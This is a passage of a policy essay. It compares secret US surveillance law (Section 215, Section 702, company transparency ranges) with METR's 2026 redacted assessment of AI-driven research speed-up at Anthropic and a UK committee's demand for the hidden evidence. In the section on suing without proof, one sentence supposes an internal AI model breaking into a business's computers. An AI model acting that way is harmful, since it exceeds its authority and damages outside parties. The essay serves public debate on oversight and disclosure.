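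The argument has no obvious limit, because it would make nearly everyone's bank and travel records relevant too. The 2006 order did not explain why the judge accepted it. The court first set out its reasoning in full in August 2013, after the programme had become public. Until then, even Manes's rule that the existence of a law must never be secret could have applied only to an order that did not explain the judge's decision.

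The privacy rules also failed for years without anyone outside knowing. In 2009, the government told the court that the NSA had been checking incoming records against a list of nearly 18,000 phone numbers, fewer than 2,000 of which met the required standard of suspicion. Judge Reggie Walton concluded that this part of the system had "never functioned effectively". The court tightened its supervision and let the collection continue.

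### The senators' warning

Ron Wyden and Mark Udall, two Democrats on the Senate Intelligence Committee, knew about the programme but could not describe it in public. The Constitution protects senators from prosecution for what they say on the Senate floor, but the Senate can punish members who reveal classified information. On May 26, 2011, as Congress prepared to extend Section 215, Wyden told the Senate that when Americans found out how their government had secretly interpreted the Patriot Act, "they will be stunned and they will be angry". Udall gave a similar warning.

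Congress extended the section for four years the same day. The senators had proposed an amendment against secret interpretations, but dropped it after the committee's chair promised a hearing. Some of the members who voted knew little more than the public. The government had prepared a classified summary of the programme for all of Congress, but the House Intelligence Committee did not share it with other House members.

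Journalists responded to the warning at once, writing about a "secret Patriot Act" without being able to say what was in it. Some outsiders guessed that the government was tracking the location of mobile phones. USA Today had come much closer in May 2006, when it reported that the NSA was building a database of Americans' phone calls, but two of the companies it named denied taking part, and the newspaper later said it could not confirm that they had. The senators were not free to say whether their warning was related to that story. A Justice Department spokesman said that Section 215 was not a secret law.

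The senators' warning did give people something to request. Before it, they would have had trouble describing the records they wanted, which is one of Pozen's complaints about deep secrets. The New York Times, the ACLU and the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, all requested records of the secret interpretation under the Freedom of Information Act and sued in October 2011 when the government refused. But a judge in New York read the disputed report in private and dismissed the newspaper's case in May 2012, and the other two cases had not produced the interpretation by the time of the leak.

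Wyden kept trying to get officials to reveal more. At a public hearing in March 2013, he asked James Clapper, the director of national intelligence, whether the NSA collected any type of data on millions of Americans. Clapper answered "No, sir", and then "not wittingly". He later apologised for the answer, calling it "clearly erroneous". Wyden knew at the time that it was wrong but could not say why in public.

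Two years of warnings led to news stories, a few lawsuits and a false answer from a senior official, but they did not end the collection or even reveal what was being collected.

### Suing without proof

Courts also would not hear a case from people who suspected surveillance unless they could show that the surveillance had affected them. The Supreme Court made that very hard to show in *Clapper v. Amnesty International USA*, decided in February 2013, a few months before the leak.

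The case concerned Section 702 of FISA, which Congress added in 2008. It lets the government collect from American companies the emails and calls of foreigners abroad, without a warrant for each person. The FISA court approves the general rules each year but not the individual targets. If an American lawyer emails a target in Pakistan, the government can collect that email.

Amnesty and other groups sued on the day the law took effect. The plaintiffs included lawyers and journalists who often spoke with people abroad who might interest American intelligence, and some had begun flying overseas to talk in person. A public statute authorized the surveillance, so they knew it existed, but they didn't know whether the government had collected any of their messages.

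The Court ruled against the plaintiffs by five votes to four. Justice Samuel Alito wrote that a threatened injury had to be "certainly impending", and that the plaintiffs' fear depended on a chain of guesses. The government would have to target one of their contacts, use Section 702 rather than another power, get the FISA court's approval, succeed in collecting the messages, and pick up the plaintiffs' own conversations. He also rejected their spending on travel as grounds to sue, since otherwise people could gain the right to sue by spending money on precautions. Justice Stephen Breyer, dissenting, wrote that the government would very likely intercept at least some of these conversations, and that courts normally act on likelihoods of this sort.

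The ruling is strong evidence against relying on general notice when the remedy is a lawsuit. The plaintiffs knew far more about Section 702 than Wyden had been able to tell anyone about Section 215, but still could not get a judge to consider whether Section 702 was constitutional.

Notifying a particular person works much better. The government's lawyers had assured the Supreme Court that it would tell criminal defendants when it used evidence from Section 702 against them, so that somebody could challenge the law. But prosecutors had not been telling defendants about evidence derived from the surveillance, and the Justice Department changed its practice later in 2013. One defendant who then received a notice, Agron Hasbajrami, had already pleaded guilty to trying to support terrorists. He brought a challenge, and in December 2024 a judge ruled that the FBI had generally needed a warrant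 to search the collected messages for his, though she did not throw out the evidence.

An AI company could give similar notice to people its internal model had affected, such as a business whose computers the model had broken into. The model would not have affected most people, so they would have no case.

### What the leak made possible

On June 5, 2013, the Guardian published a four-page FISA court order that required a Verizon subsidiary to hand over all its customers' call records every day. The ACLU was one of those customers, so it no longer had to guess whether the government had its records, and it sued within a week.

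The government also began to publish documents it had refused to release. In September 2013, it gave the Electronic Frontier Foundation hundreds of pages in response to the 2011 lawsuit, including court opinions about the violations of the privacy rules. The senators' warning deserves some credit because it had prompted the suit, but the government had fought the suit for almost two years and released the pages within months of the leak.

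Outsiders could then argue about whether the programme worked and was legal. A federal privacy board reported in January 2014 that it had found no case in which the programme made a concrete difference to the outcome of a terrorism investigation. In May 2015, the federal appeals court in New York ruled that Section 215 had never authorised the collection. The judges thought the government had stretched "relevant" far beyond its normal meaning. They also rejected the claim that Congress had approved this interpretation by renewing the law in 2011, because the public and many members of Congress did not know about it.

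Congress passed the USA FREEDOM Act the following month. It banned bulk collection under Section 215 and required each request to use a specific term, such as a person's name or a phone number. It also let companies publish, in ranges, the number of orders they received. To address secret interpretations, the act requires the director of national intelligence to review every FISA court opinion that contains a significant interpretation of the law and publish as much of it as practicable. If secrecy requires withholding the whole opinion, the attorney general must publish a summary of the interpretation instead.

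If this rule had existed in 2006, officials might have had to say that the court allowed bulk collection of phone records. But the review has no deadline, and the officials who carry it out work for the government that wanted the opinion. The government also argued that the duty did not apply to opinions from before the act. The ACLU asked the courts to release the older opinions, but the Supreme Court declined to hear the case in 2021.

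The 2013 leak was a fairly modest disclosure in one respect, although the contrast with 2011 seems to favour the critics. The Verizon order did not name a suspect or explain how analysts searched the records, and the ACLU could have sued just as well if an official had said, "We collect the phone records of Verizon's customers in bulk." That statement gives content that Wyden's warning lacked, but it reveals little more about the programme than that it exists. The senators' notice was so weak because they could name only the statute behind the secret, not the kind of secret it was.

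This disclosure is also hard to separate from the others that Snowden made. A day after the Verizon story, the Washington Post and the Guardian reported on a programme for collecting data from Google, Facebook and other companies, and months of further revelations followed. A single official sentence about phone records would probably have enabled the lawsuit, but it might not have led Congress to act.

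### Section 702 and the company nobody could name

The published opinions have since given Congress details to argue over. One that the government released in May 2023 described more than 278,000 improper FBI searches of Section 702 data, including searches for people at racial justice protests and for 19,000 donors to a political campaign. When Section 702 came up for renewal in April 2024, a House amendment to require the FBI to get a warrant before searching for Americans' messages failed on a tie, 212 to 212.

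Members of Congress had much more trouble debating another change in the same renewal. The FISA court and its appeals court had ruled that a company did not have to assist with Section 702 surveillance because it did not fit the law's definition of a communications provider. The government published the rulings in 2023 but blacked out what kind of company it was. Congress then expanded the definition to cover any service provider with access to equipment used to send or store communications, with a few exceptions, such as hotels and restaurants.

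Critics pointed out that this could include an office landlord or a company that repairs routers. Supporters replied that the government had a much narrower target in mind, but that target was secret. The New York Times reported that the target was data centres for cloud computing. The Justice Department promised to use the new power only against the type of company in the court case, again without officially naming it.

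Everyone therefore knew that a secret of a stated kind existed, which was enough for members of the public to object to the broad wording and for senators to get the department's promise in writing. But they could not easily propose better wording, because a definition that covered only the target would have revealed it. Mark Warner, who chaired the Senate Intelligence Committee, later backed an amendment that would have limited the definition to the type of company in the secret rulings, without naming that type. Congress left the amendment out of the final defence bill that December. The broad definition stayed in the law, so people had to rely on the department's promise, which they could not check.

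The 2024 act extended Section 702 only until April 2026. A month before it expired, Wyden warned the Senate about another piece of secret law, this one connected to Section 702. He said it directly affected Americans' privacy, that several administrations had refused his requests to declassify it, and that people would again be "stunned" when they learned about it. Congress could not agree on a long renewal by the April deadline and passed a short extension. But members disagreed mostly about whether the FBI should need a warrant, a familiar question they could discuss in detail. Wyden's warning gave them a reason to distrust what they had been told, but it contained very little they could use to write a bill.

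Disclosure by the executive branch itself was not clearly more effective. In February 2022, the CIA released documents confirming that it had a bulk collection programme that operated outside the laws Congress had written for surveillance and collected some information about Americans. The CIA kept the type of information secret. The release drew some criticism, but Congress passed no law to restrict the programme.

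### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

The AI episode began with a much more specific disclosure. METR wanted to know how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. Its staff worked at the company from August 12 to October 29, 2026, doing the work of about two and a half full-time people, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They interviewed about fifteen employees and studied internal data on test scores, computing power, staff numbers and the use of AI. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models for the work. The team did not try the unreleased models or ask to, as Brinsa notes in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026).

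Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. This applied to well-specified tasks, which have a clear goal and a result that someone can grade. AP (2026) summarised the finding more broadly, saying that Anthropic was developing its AI systems about twice as quickly as a year earlier.

METR's estimate of the speed-up was very uncertain. It calculated a speed-up of about 1.9 times from Anthropic's capability index, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. That interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score, and other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave results from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from every developer, it got 1.4. It would not have been surprised if the true figure was nearer 1.3 or 3.

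METR was even less certain about the cause. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the current speed-up, though other factors had probably mattered more in late 2025. One employee thought hiring was the biggest factor. In informal polls, staff said that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. This is weak evidence of the company's overall pace, since staff may write an experiment in an hour and still wait days for a computer to run it.

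Anthropic could remove any information that was not already public. In return, METR could publish a redaction statement, a note on whether the company had removed anything and whether METR's conclusions depended on it. METR wrote in its statement that Anthropic "redacted a majority of the evidence we found most informative". It also listed the subjects of the missing evidence, which included estimates of algorithmic progress, details of what was slowing the research down, and forecasts. METR explained that some of the redactions were hard even to describe without revealing what they hid.

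This made the published report easier to judge. A reader who saw only the test scores might have dismissed METR's estimate, thinking it was based mainly on a noisy index. From the statement, readers could learn that METR had other evidence it thought more informative, and see how much depended on trusting METR. Bot Mutiny adds that, before METR had reached a conclusion, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between safety and making models more capable. Readers know the check was dropped only because METR reported it.

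METR also read a private version of Anthropic's August risk report. The public version said that AI was speeding up the company's research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version gave a central estimate of just under two, which the company thought was more likely too high than too low, though it considered a figure above two plausible. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one indicator and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative, according to Brinsa. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the models of July 15 posed little risk of catastrophe but thought they might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. A bare statement that a fuller version existed would have revealed neither point. People learned them because a reviewer had read both versions and could say how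 they differed.

### How far to trust the reviewer

A redaction statement is useful only if the reviewer is free to make it. METR had less freedom in an earlier review of another part of the August report. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, say that Anthropic could veto the whole review but made no redactions. That is reassuring about the published review, but if Anthropic had used its veto, the public might never have known there was a review to ask for.

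The reviewer may also hold back to keep its access. METR acknowledges that criticising redactions could affect whether companies let it in again. In its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which covered several companies, METR says its relationships with them influenced some of its decisions, including having "a relatively high bar" for which redactions to contest, though it stands by the conclusions. A reader can't tell from a redaction statement how many of the redactions a tougher reviewer would have contested.

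Anthropic defends this arrangement by saying that it cannot publish everything that bears on safety, because some of it would help malicious users or competitors. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), it therefore offers deep access to outsiders, who publish their evidence and conclusions. After the assessment came out, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but argued that the redacted details could show other labs how to go faster. This is a plausible reason to withhold estimates of algorithmic progress from the public, but it does not explain why METR should be the only outside body to see them.

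### The committee asks for the rest

The House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee could have used the missing evidence. It had opened an inquiry into AI at the end of September and questioned senior staff from Anthropic and three other companies on October 13. On November 18, it published *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a report on the gaps in British AI regulation. The gaps included the lack of legal powers to get access to models, weak independent checks of companies' safety claims, and too little control over internal deployment.

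Nine days later, the committee's chair, Liam Byrne, wrote to Anthropic asking for the unredacted assessment by December 4. He would also accept the missing material in another form, and he asked for the reason for each redaction (Faisal, 2026, *UK Parliament Demands Anthropic Hand Over Unredacted METR Safety Report*). Byrne could make this precise request because METR had said who removed the evidence, what it was about and how much it mattered. No member of Congress outside the intelligence committees could have written an equivalent letter about Section 215 based on Wyden's warning.

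Anthropic refused on the day of the deadline. Its head of UK and Ireland replied by letter that the material was commercially sensitive and could speed up other AI developers (White, 2026). White agreed with METR's main conclusions and conceded that the redactions made them hard to verify, calling this "a trade-off, and one that we continue to assess". White gave one reason for all the redactions and did not address each one.

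Byrne (2026) replied the same day and asked for a confidential copy by December 11. He argued that the danger of helping rivals was a reason not to publish the evidence, but that it did not prevent the company from showing it to a committee in confidence. He also said the refusal reinforced concerns that AI companies were putting competition ahead of public safety.

Byrne has the stronger argument here. Eleven members of Parliament are unlikely to use the evidence to train a rival model. They or their staff could leak it, and each extra reader adds some risk, but Anthropic did not make that argument in its letter. The company could reduce the risk by letting the members read the report in a closed room without keeping copies.

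His position is weaker in practice. A Commons committee can formally order people in Britain to produce documents, but it can do little to punish those who refuse, and papers and people abroad are even harder to reach. Such orders have occasionally worked. In 2018, another committee obtained internal Facebook documents from the founder of an American software company, who was visiting London with the papers on his laptop. But he had opposed Facebook in a lawsuit, and the committee did not have to get the documents from Facebook itself.

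### What would settle the disagreement

In both episodes, a notice that something was secret led people to ask for it within days or weeks. This supports the claim that nobody asks about a secret they do not suspect. The 2026 notice also led the company to give a public explanation within a month, while the Justice Department was still denying in 2011 that any secret law existed. It probably helped that METR's statement was more specific and came from someone who could not be accused of guessing.

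But the request in the AI case had not produced the secret by December 5, 2026, and the request in the surveillance case had not produced it before the 2013 leak. Disclosing that a secret exists seems to help people start an inquiry but do little to help them finish it. Requesters also had more help from the law in the surveillance case. The Freedom of Information Act gave them a right to sue for records, and the Constitution gave them grounds to challenge the programme once they could prove that it affected them. Neither law gives an ordinary person a right to see a private company's evidence about its models, so a notice about an AI model may achieve even less unless a legislature or regulator has the power to demand the undisclosed information.

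If Anthropic answers the second letter by giving the committee a confidential copy, a redaction statement will have led to disclosure of the content, at least to an overseer, in about five weeks and without a leak. A second refusal would suggest that overseers need a legal right of access as well as a notice. Either answer would be only one case, and a company that had just listed its shares might give in to public pressure that a smaller developer could ignore.

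A better test would follow every redaction statement and official warning for a couple of years and record whether anyone asked for the hidden material, whether they got it, and whether that was because of a leak or a court order. It would have to include forgotten warnings, because the well-known ones are mostly those that a leak later proved right.

It would also help to know how much people lose by not seeing the evidence. Several experts who had no part in METR's assessment could read the redacted material in confidence and estimate Anthropic's speed-up themselves. If their estimates were regularly close to METR's, the public could rely on a reviewer's conclusion and a redaction statement for many purposes. If they disagreed widely, a committee would have good reason to insist on seeing the evidence before acting.

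Wyden's March 2026 warning is the closest comparison with 2011, because he is again describing a secret interpretation of the law that he cannot reveal. This time, the USA FREEDOM Act requires officials to review major court opinions for release. If the government publishes the interpretation without a leak, that would be good evidence that a warning without details can work when the law gives officials a duty to follow it up.

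## Does a published count give away what is counted?

The USA FREEDOM Act lets companies report secret surveillance demands only in wide ranges, because officials believe exact totals would help spies and terrorists. Publishing a count of secret AI models raises a similar worry. It is perhaps the simplest way to tell people that such models exist without describing any of them, but a rival or a thief might be able to work out a good deal from it.

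### From silence to ranges

American companies receive two main kinds of national security demand. With a national security letter, the FBI can require records such as a subscriber's name and billing history without asking a judge first. A FISA order, which usually comes from the FISA court, can require the messages themselves. The company generally has to keep both kinds secret. Before 2014, the government also treated the totals as classified, as Judge Daniel Bress explained in *Twitter, Inc. v. Garland* (2023). A company that had received 40 orders could not tell its customers the number, or even that it had received any.

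Snowden's leaks in June 2013 made this awkward for the companies by giving many people the impression that technology firms were handing over data on everyone. According to an Electronic Frontier Foundation timeline, Google asked the government on June 11 for permission to publish its totals and petitioned the FISA court a week later. Yahoo, Microsoft, LinkedIn and Facebook filed similar requests.

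The government offered companies two limited ways to report requests that summer. A company could publish a single total for all criminal and national security requests for customer data, in bands of 1,000. Facebook did this, announcing that it had received between 9,000 and 10,000 requests in the second half of 2012. These ranged from searches for missing children to national security demands, so a reader couldn't tell whether Facebook had received no FISA orders or thousands. Alternatively, a company could give the exact number of criminal requests and a range for national security letters, but then it had to leave out FISA orders.

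The companies got better terms on January 27, 2014. A letter from the Office of the Deputy Attorney General (2014) let the five of them report each kind of national security demand separately in bands of 1,000, or all kinds together in bands of 250. In a joint statement, *New Reporting Methods for National Security Orders* (2014), James Clapper and the attorney general, Eric Holder, maintained that the figures had been "properly classified until today". Officials had decided that the public's interest in the figures now outweighed the risk, though the figures were no less sensitive than the day before. The Justice Department (2014) also told the FISA court that the same limits applied to other companies in a similar position, including some that had taken no part in the talks.

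The letter required a company to leave the first order it received for a new product out of its reports for two years, if the order would reveal that the government was collecting data from a service nobody knew it was watching. The company could in effect give a Glomar response within its published count, by warning readers that its figures "may or may not include" such orders, as long as it didn't say whether it had received any.

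Congress wrote the ranges into law in 2015 and added two narrower ones. The current rules, in *Public reporting by persons subject to orders*, 50 U.S.C. 1874, let a company choose one of four formats.

| Bands | What the company counts | Period covered | Delay before publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 wide, from 0–999 | National security letters, FISA orders for content and other FISA orders, each separately | 180 days | None for letters; at least 180 days for FISA orders; 540 days for the first order on a new service |
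| 500 wide, from 0–499 | The same, with less detail about the legal powers used | 180 days | The same |
| 250 wide, from 0–249 | All demands combined | 180 days | None |
| 100 wide, from 0–99 | All demands combined | One year | At least one year |

In each format, the company can also publish, in bands of the same width, how many "selectors" (identifiers such as email addresses or phone numbers) the demands targeted. The government and a company can agree on other terms.

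The 540-day rule replaced the two-year delay and, unlike it, doesn't depend on the government designating an order as specially sensitive. It doesn't cover an upgrade to a service the public already uses. If a company has received only one order for its new service, the delay seems almost unnecessary, because the lowest band would conceal the order anyway. The delay matters more for the number of selectors, since a single Section 702 directive can cover many accounts and could push the published figure into a higher band.

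According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (2026), Section 702 expired on June 12, 2026, but directives already in force continue until they run out, and the FISA court reportedly approved another year of surveillance in March. The reporting rules are in a different part of FISA, so companies can still publish their ranges.

### What a range from zero conceals

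The third format conceals whether a company received any national security demands only if it received fewer than 250. Suppose one company received none in the past six months and another received 200. Both publish "0–249", so readers can't tell whether either received any. A third company, with 260 demands, has to publish "250–499", which reveals that it received at least 250.

The band hides whether a company received any demands because it starts at 0. A range of 0–9 would hide this just as well as 0–249. If the range began at 1, a company with 200 demands would publish "1–249" and a company with none would publish "0". Readers would then know which of them had received demands, but still have very little idea how many.

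Officials have a reason for starting the reported ranges at zero. A spy who knows that the government has sent a company no demands may conclude that its service is safe for sending messages. And if every company that had received no demands could say so, people could infer that the companies that stayed silent had received some, as with the CIA's campus contacts.

A law on internal models would involve the same choice. Suppose each developer had to report how many models above some level of capability it uses internally, and one developer has none while another has three.

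| Form of the report | Developer with none | Developer with three | What a reader learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Range from zero | 0–4 | 0–4 | Neither has more than four |
| Zero, or a range from one | 0 | 1–4 | Which developer has such a model |
| Exact number | 0 | 3 | How many each has |

Only the last two forms are existence disclosures. Suppose a rival thinks the second developer is equally likely to have no such models, one, two or three. The report "0–4" leaves those odds unchanged. The report "1–4" raises the chance that at least one model exists from 75% to 100%, but the rival still doesn't know whether there are one, two or three. With the exact number, the rival knows how many there are.

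A series of reports reveals more than a single one. If the exact number rises from two in March to three in June, rivals know that the developer started using a new model that spring. Reporting "1–4" in both months would hide this. But a range can't hide when the first model appears, because the report has to change from "0" to "1–4", so only a delay in reporting can obscure that date.

Copying the 540-day delay from surveillance law would defeat the purpose of disclosure. On Anthropic's older trend, its models would gain about 20 points in 540 days, four times the average gap Brinton estimated between the company's internal and public models. By the time the public heard about a model, the company would probably have released a better one. In a three-month delay, the gain on the same trend would be only three or four points.

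### Twitter's nine-year lawsuit

On April 1, 2014, Twitter sent the FBI a two-page draft report on the demands it had received in the second half of 2013. Twitter wanted to publish exact numbers, including zero for any type of order it had not received. It also proposed ranges much narrower than the official ones and starting at one: 1–99 for letters and FISA orders separately, or 1–24 for everything together.

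The FBI replied in September that the figures were classified, but it was willing to let Twitter tell its users that "only an infinitesimally small percentage" of them had been affected. Twitter could therefore reassure users but not give them a number they could check. Twitter sued in October, arguing that the restriction violated its First Amendment right to free speech.

Jay Tabb, who ran the FBI's national security branch, gave the government's fullest public explanation. He argued that exact figures would show whether surveillance of Twitter was growing or shrinking, whether the government was collecting people's messages or only records about them, and whether Twitter had ever received a particular type of order. An adversary could use this information to decide where to communicate. For example, if three messaging services reported 0, 3 and 400 orders, a spy might choose the one with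 none. Tabb also expected other companies to demand the same freedom to publish exact figures if Twitter won, which would let adversaries compare services across the industry. This concern is a version of the mosaic theory.

This is plausible, but the figures would be a poor guide for a careful spy. A service may have 400 orders because it has far more users than others, and one with no orders this year can receive one tomorrow. The government also lets companies publish exact numbers of criminal requests, although a drug dealer can compare services as easily as a spy can. Officials could answer that a foreign intelligence agency is more patient than a drug dealer and better at combining small clues. They could also say that an exact zero is more revealing than any other number, because it may expose something the government cannot collect.

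The public can't easily tell how good the evidence was. The trial judge at first found the government's case insufficient, then ruled in the government's favor after reading more detailed secret statements. One of Twitter's lawyers passed a background check, but the government still refused to show him the secret evidence, saying he had no need to know it.

In March 2023, the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, also ruled for the government. It applied strict scrutiny, which requires the government to show a compelling reason for restricting speech and to keep the restriction narrow. Bress wrote that the court's reasoning depended "principally" on the classified material. Judge Lawrence VanDyke agreed with the result but thought Tabb's public statement was enough to decide the case. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, which had supported Twitter in court, called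 the decision "a new low in judicial deference to classification and national security".

By then the figures were more than nine years old, which made the risk less plausible, because few adversaries would choose a messaging service in 2023 based on how many orders it had received in 2013. Some demands were also no longer secret. In January 2017, Twitter had published two national security letters, from 2015 and 2016, after the FBI lifted its ban on discussing them. But Twitter still could not say whether it had received any in the second half of 2013.

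The Supreme Court declined to hear the case on January 8, 2024. *US Supreme Court rejects X Corp's surveillance disclosure challenge* (Raymond, 2024) reported that Twitter, by then called X, had told the justices it was "critical" to set clear standards for what technology companies could say. But according to SCOTUSblog's *X Corp. v. Garland*, the company's appeal raised only the procedures the government must follow and how strict the constitutional test should be. The refusal therefore left the restriction in place without settling whether publishing exact figures is dangerous.

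### Totals that governments publish

The US government publishes much more exact figures about its own surveillance than it lets companies publish. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence's *Annual Statistical Transparency Report* (2026) estimates that Section 702 surveillance had 349,823 targets in 2025, up from 291,824 the year before. The FISA court also issued 278 orders that require probable cause, covering 606 targets, of whom 49 were Americans or others with similar legal protection.

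In 2025, the court issued only one order for a pen register or similar device, which records the numbers a phone calls but not the conversations. In 2023 it issued none. The government thus publishes counts as low as zero and one, which it forbids Twitter to do. This isn't necessarily inconsistent, because a national total doesn't show which company received an order. A spy could learn from it that the government rarely uses this tool, but not which service to avoid.

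Officials seem to worry more about explaining the figures than about publishing them. ODNI says that it often cannot explain a rise or fall without revealing sensitive information. Yet it has published these reports since 2014 and includes more than the law requires, so it probably doesn't think the totals are causing serious harm. Officials can sometimes release content as well as totals. In January 2025, the FISA court rejected an application involving a classified surveillance technique, and officials released the court's opinion that July. Since 2024, the law has given them 180 days to review major opinions for release, whereas the 2015 act set no deadline.

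The statistics have also been useful in the dispute over whether the FBI should need a warrant to search Section 702 data for Americans' messages. Such searches fell from 119,383 in 2022 to 7,413 in 2025, according to *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026). Supporters of the programme can cite the drop as evidence that the FBI's internal rules are working, while opponents can reply that thousands of searches a year still take place without a judge's approval.

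Officials defended the secrecy of the total intelligence budget for much longer. The CIA's director, George Tenet, first disclosed the total, $26.6 billion, in 1997, after a lawsuit by the Federation of American Scientists, a group that campaigns against excessive secrecy. He disclosed the next year's figure too but then stopped, arguing that a series of totals would show adversaries the trend. For example, they might connect a sudden rise with other information and guess that the United States was building a new spy satellite. A judge accepted this argument in 1999.

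Congress rejected Tenet's view in 2007 and required the total to be published every year, unless the president decides that publication would damage national security. The series of totals that Tenet feared now covers nearly two decades, and no official has publicly linked it to the loss of a satellite or an agent. The total fell by about $5 billion in 2013, mainly because of cuts that Congress had imposed across the whole government, which were already public. The detailed budget that Snowden leaked that year revealed far more, including how much each agency received and what some of the money was for. This suggests that publishing a breakdown can be dangerous even if publishing the total is not.

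Patent secrecy orders are a simpler case. Under a 1951 law, the US patent office can forbid an inventor from publishing or discussing an invention if a defence agency considers it a threat to national security. The inventor generally can't even reveal that the invention exists. But the office releases the number of orders in force, which was 5,135 in 2010 and about 6,000 in the early 2020s. Officials have worried about what individual inventions would reveal, not about the total, and publishing the total does not seem to have harmed anyone. Because there are thousands of orders covering many technologies, an adversary can learn almost nothing about any one of them from the total.

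The government is more secretive about software flaws. When an agency finds a flaw that nobody has fixed, officials decide whether to tell the manufacturer or keep the flaw for spying. In 2015, the NSA said that it disclosed 91% of the flaws it reviewed, but it did not say how many it had reviewed. The remaining 9% would be nine flaws if it had reviewed 100, but 450 if it had reviewed 5,000. The NSA added that manufacturers had fixed some of the undisclosed flaws before it could tell them.

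A later law required a public count of the flaws that the government discloses, but not of those it keeps. Officials reported that they had disclosed 39 in 2023, including ten that had gone through review in earlier years. Readers could infer from the ten that the government had been holding some flaws back, but not how many it still held. The government probably fears that the full number would show adversaries the size of its arsenal, and that a sudden jump would encourage them to search their own systems. It has never published that number, so nobody can point to harm from doing so.

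In the other cases, the lack of visible harm is encouraging but not conclusive. The government might not notice if a spy changed his habits after reading a statistic, and if it did, it would probably keep quiet. Still, officials who can see the secret evidence have kept publishing these totals for years and have sometimes added to them.

### What AI companies publish

AI companies already use the surveillance ranges to report demands for their customers' data. OpenAI reported that it received 0–249 national security demands in the second half of 2025, affecting 0–249 accounts. It would have reported the same ranges if it had received none. Anthropic's report on government requests also has a section on national security demands. Google, Meta and Microsoft have published company-wide ranges for years, so readers can't tell how many demands concerned an AI product.

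OpenAI can publish exact counts of ordinary requests. According to its *Trust & transparency* page, in the first half of 2026 it received 620 requests for information other than content, 146 for content and 28 in emergencies. Someone planning a crime with a chatbot's help could use these numbers to judge the risk, but governments tolerate this.

Tabb's argument applies fairly well to these reports, because a spy might choose between chatbots as he chooses between messaging services. It does not apply to a count of internal models, because outsiders cannot use those anyway. That removes the main reason for starting the range at zero, so a law on internal models could require developers with none to report "0".

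### Counting a handful of companies

AI has a different problem because it has so few developers. Suppose a regulator announces that developers have seven internal models above the threshold in total. If only two developers report, the one with four models can subtract its own number and learn that its rival has three. If three developers report, each learns only the combined total of the other two. Statistical offices have long faced this problem when they publish sales figures for small industries. Many refuse to publish a total that comes from fewer than three firms, or nearly all from one firm.

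A count of companies can identify them too. If a regulator says that five out of five developers have a model well ahead of their public ones, it has in effect named them all. A count of zero out of five also reveals every developer's status. If the count is one out of five, readers can't be sure which developer it is, but after METR's chart and Mills's report, most would suspect Anthropic or OpenAI. A range such as 1–4 would rule out zero and five but leave those suspicions roughly unchanged.

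A count that identifies a company is a serious problem for a regulator that has promised to keep each company's report confidential. It is much less of a problem for a law that requires each company to publish its own notice, because such a law is meant to tell people which company has the model. Legislators who have already decided that the public should know this can't reasonably object that a notice would identify the company. To object to the notice, they would have to show that publishing the number itself does harm.

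The number would probably interest rivals more than the public. If a developer has three advanced internal models instead of one, it may be pursuing several lines of research at once, which a competitor would like to know. Most other people care whether any of the models is far ahead of what they can use. A developer with one extraordinary model may deserve more attention than a developer with five that are slightly better than its public model. Publishing "at least one" instead of an exact count would give the public most of the benefit and help competitors less.

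It is also hard to say what counts as one model. ODNI has to explain at length how it counts surveillance. Four orders against the same person count as four orders but one target, and a renewal counts as a new order, while an amendment to an existing order does not. Developers would need similar rules, because a company that retrains its model every week could describe the results after three months as one model or as a dozen. A company that had to report only whether it had at least one model would find the disclosure harder to manipulate, though it could still argue about whether a model was above the threshold.

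### Testing the fear

The government could check its prediction about surveillance. Classification ordinarily lasts ten years, although officials can extend it to 25, so the FBI could consider releasing Twitter's 2013 figures and explaining what an adversary could have done with them. An inspector general with access to the secret records could also check whether targets switched services after companies began publishing the new ranges in 2014, because the agencies know which services their targets used before and after. If targets left the services that reported high numbers and moved to those that reported 0–249, Tabb's fear was justified. The inspector would have to compare the services with one another, because Snowden's leaks had probably made many targets more careful on every service.

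For AI, a regulator could run a trial before publishing anything. It could give two groups of industry experts the same public information about the leading developers in an earlier period, such as the spring of 2026, and give one group the counts that a disclosure law would have produced as well. It could then ask both groups which company had the strongest internal model, when the company finished training it and how the company improved it. The regulator could check the answers against the companies' confidential records.

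If experts who saw the counts did no better than those who didn't, the counts would have given rivals nothing useful. If the counts helped experts to date a training run, the regulator could try wider ranges or a short delay and repeat the trial. It should also run the trial with legislators' staff and journalists, to see whether the counts helped them ask better questions. If the counts made no difference to them either, a law requiring counts would be safe, but there would be little reason to pass it.

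## What follows when a developer announces a capability it withholds

When a developer admits that it has a secret model, outsiders may demand the details, try to guess them, or assume the worst about whatever the developer leaves out. Economists have studied such reactions since the early 1980s, mostly among buyers and investors who know less about a company's products or finances than the company does. Their theory suggests that disclosing that a model exists can sometimes lead a developer to disclose the details too, even if no law requires it. Several announcements in 2026 give a first idea of how well the theory fits AI.

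### When silence looks like bad news

Suppose every used car has a mechanic's report that scores its quality from 0 to 1, and sellers can hide the report but cannot forge it. If no seller showed a report, buyers would treat each car as average and value it at 0.5. Every seller with a score above 0.5 would therefore have a reason to show the report. Buyers would then realise that the hidden scores were all below 0.5 and value those cars at 0.25. That would give sellers above 0.25 a reason to show their reports too, and the process would continue until only the worst car's report was hidden. Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each published a version of this argument in 1981, and economists call the process unravelling.

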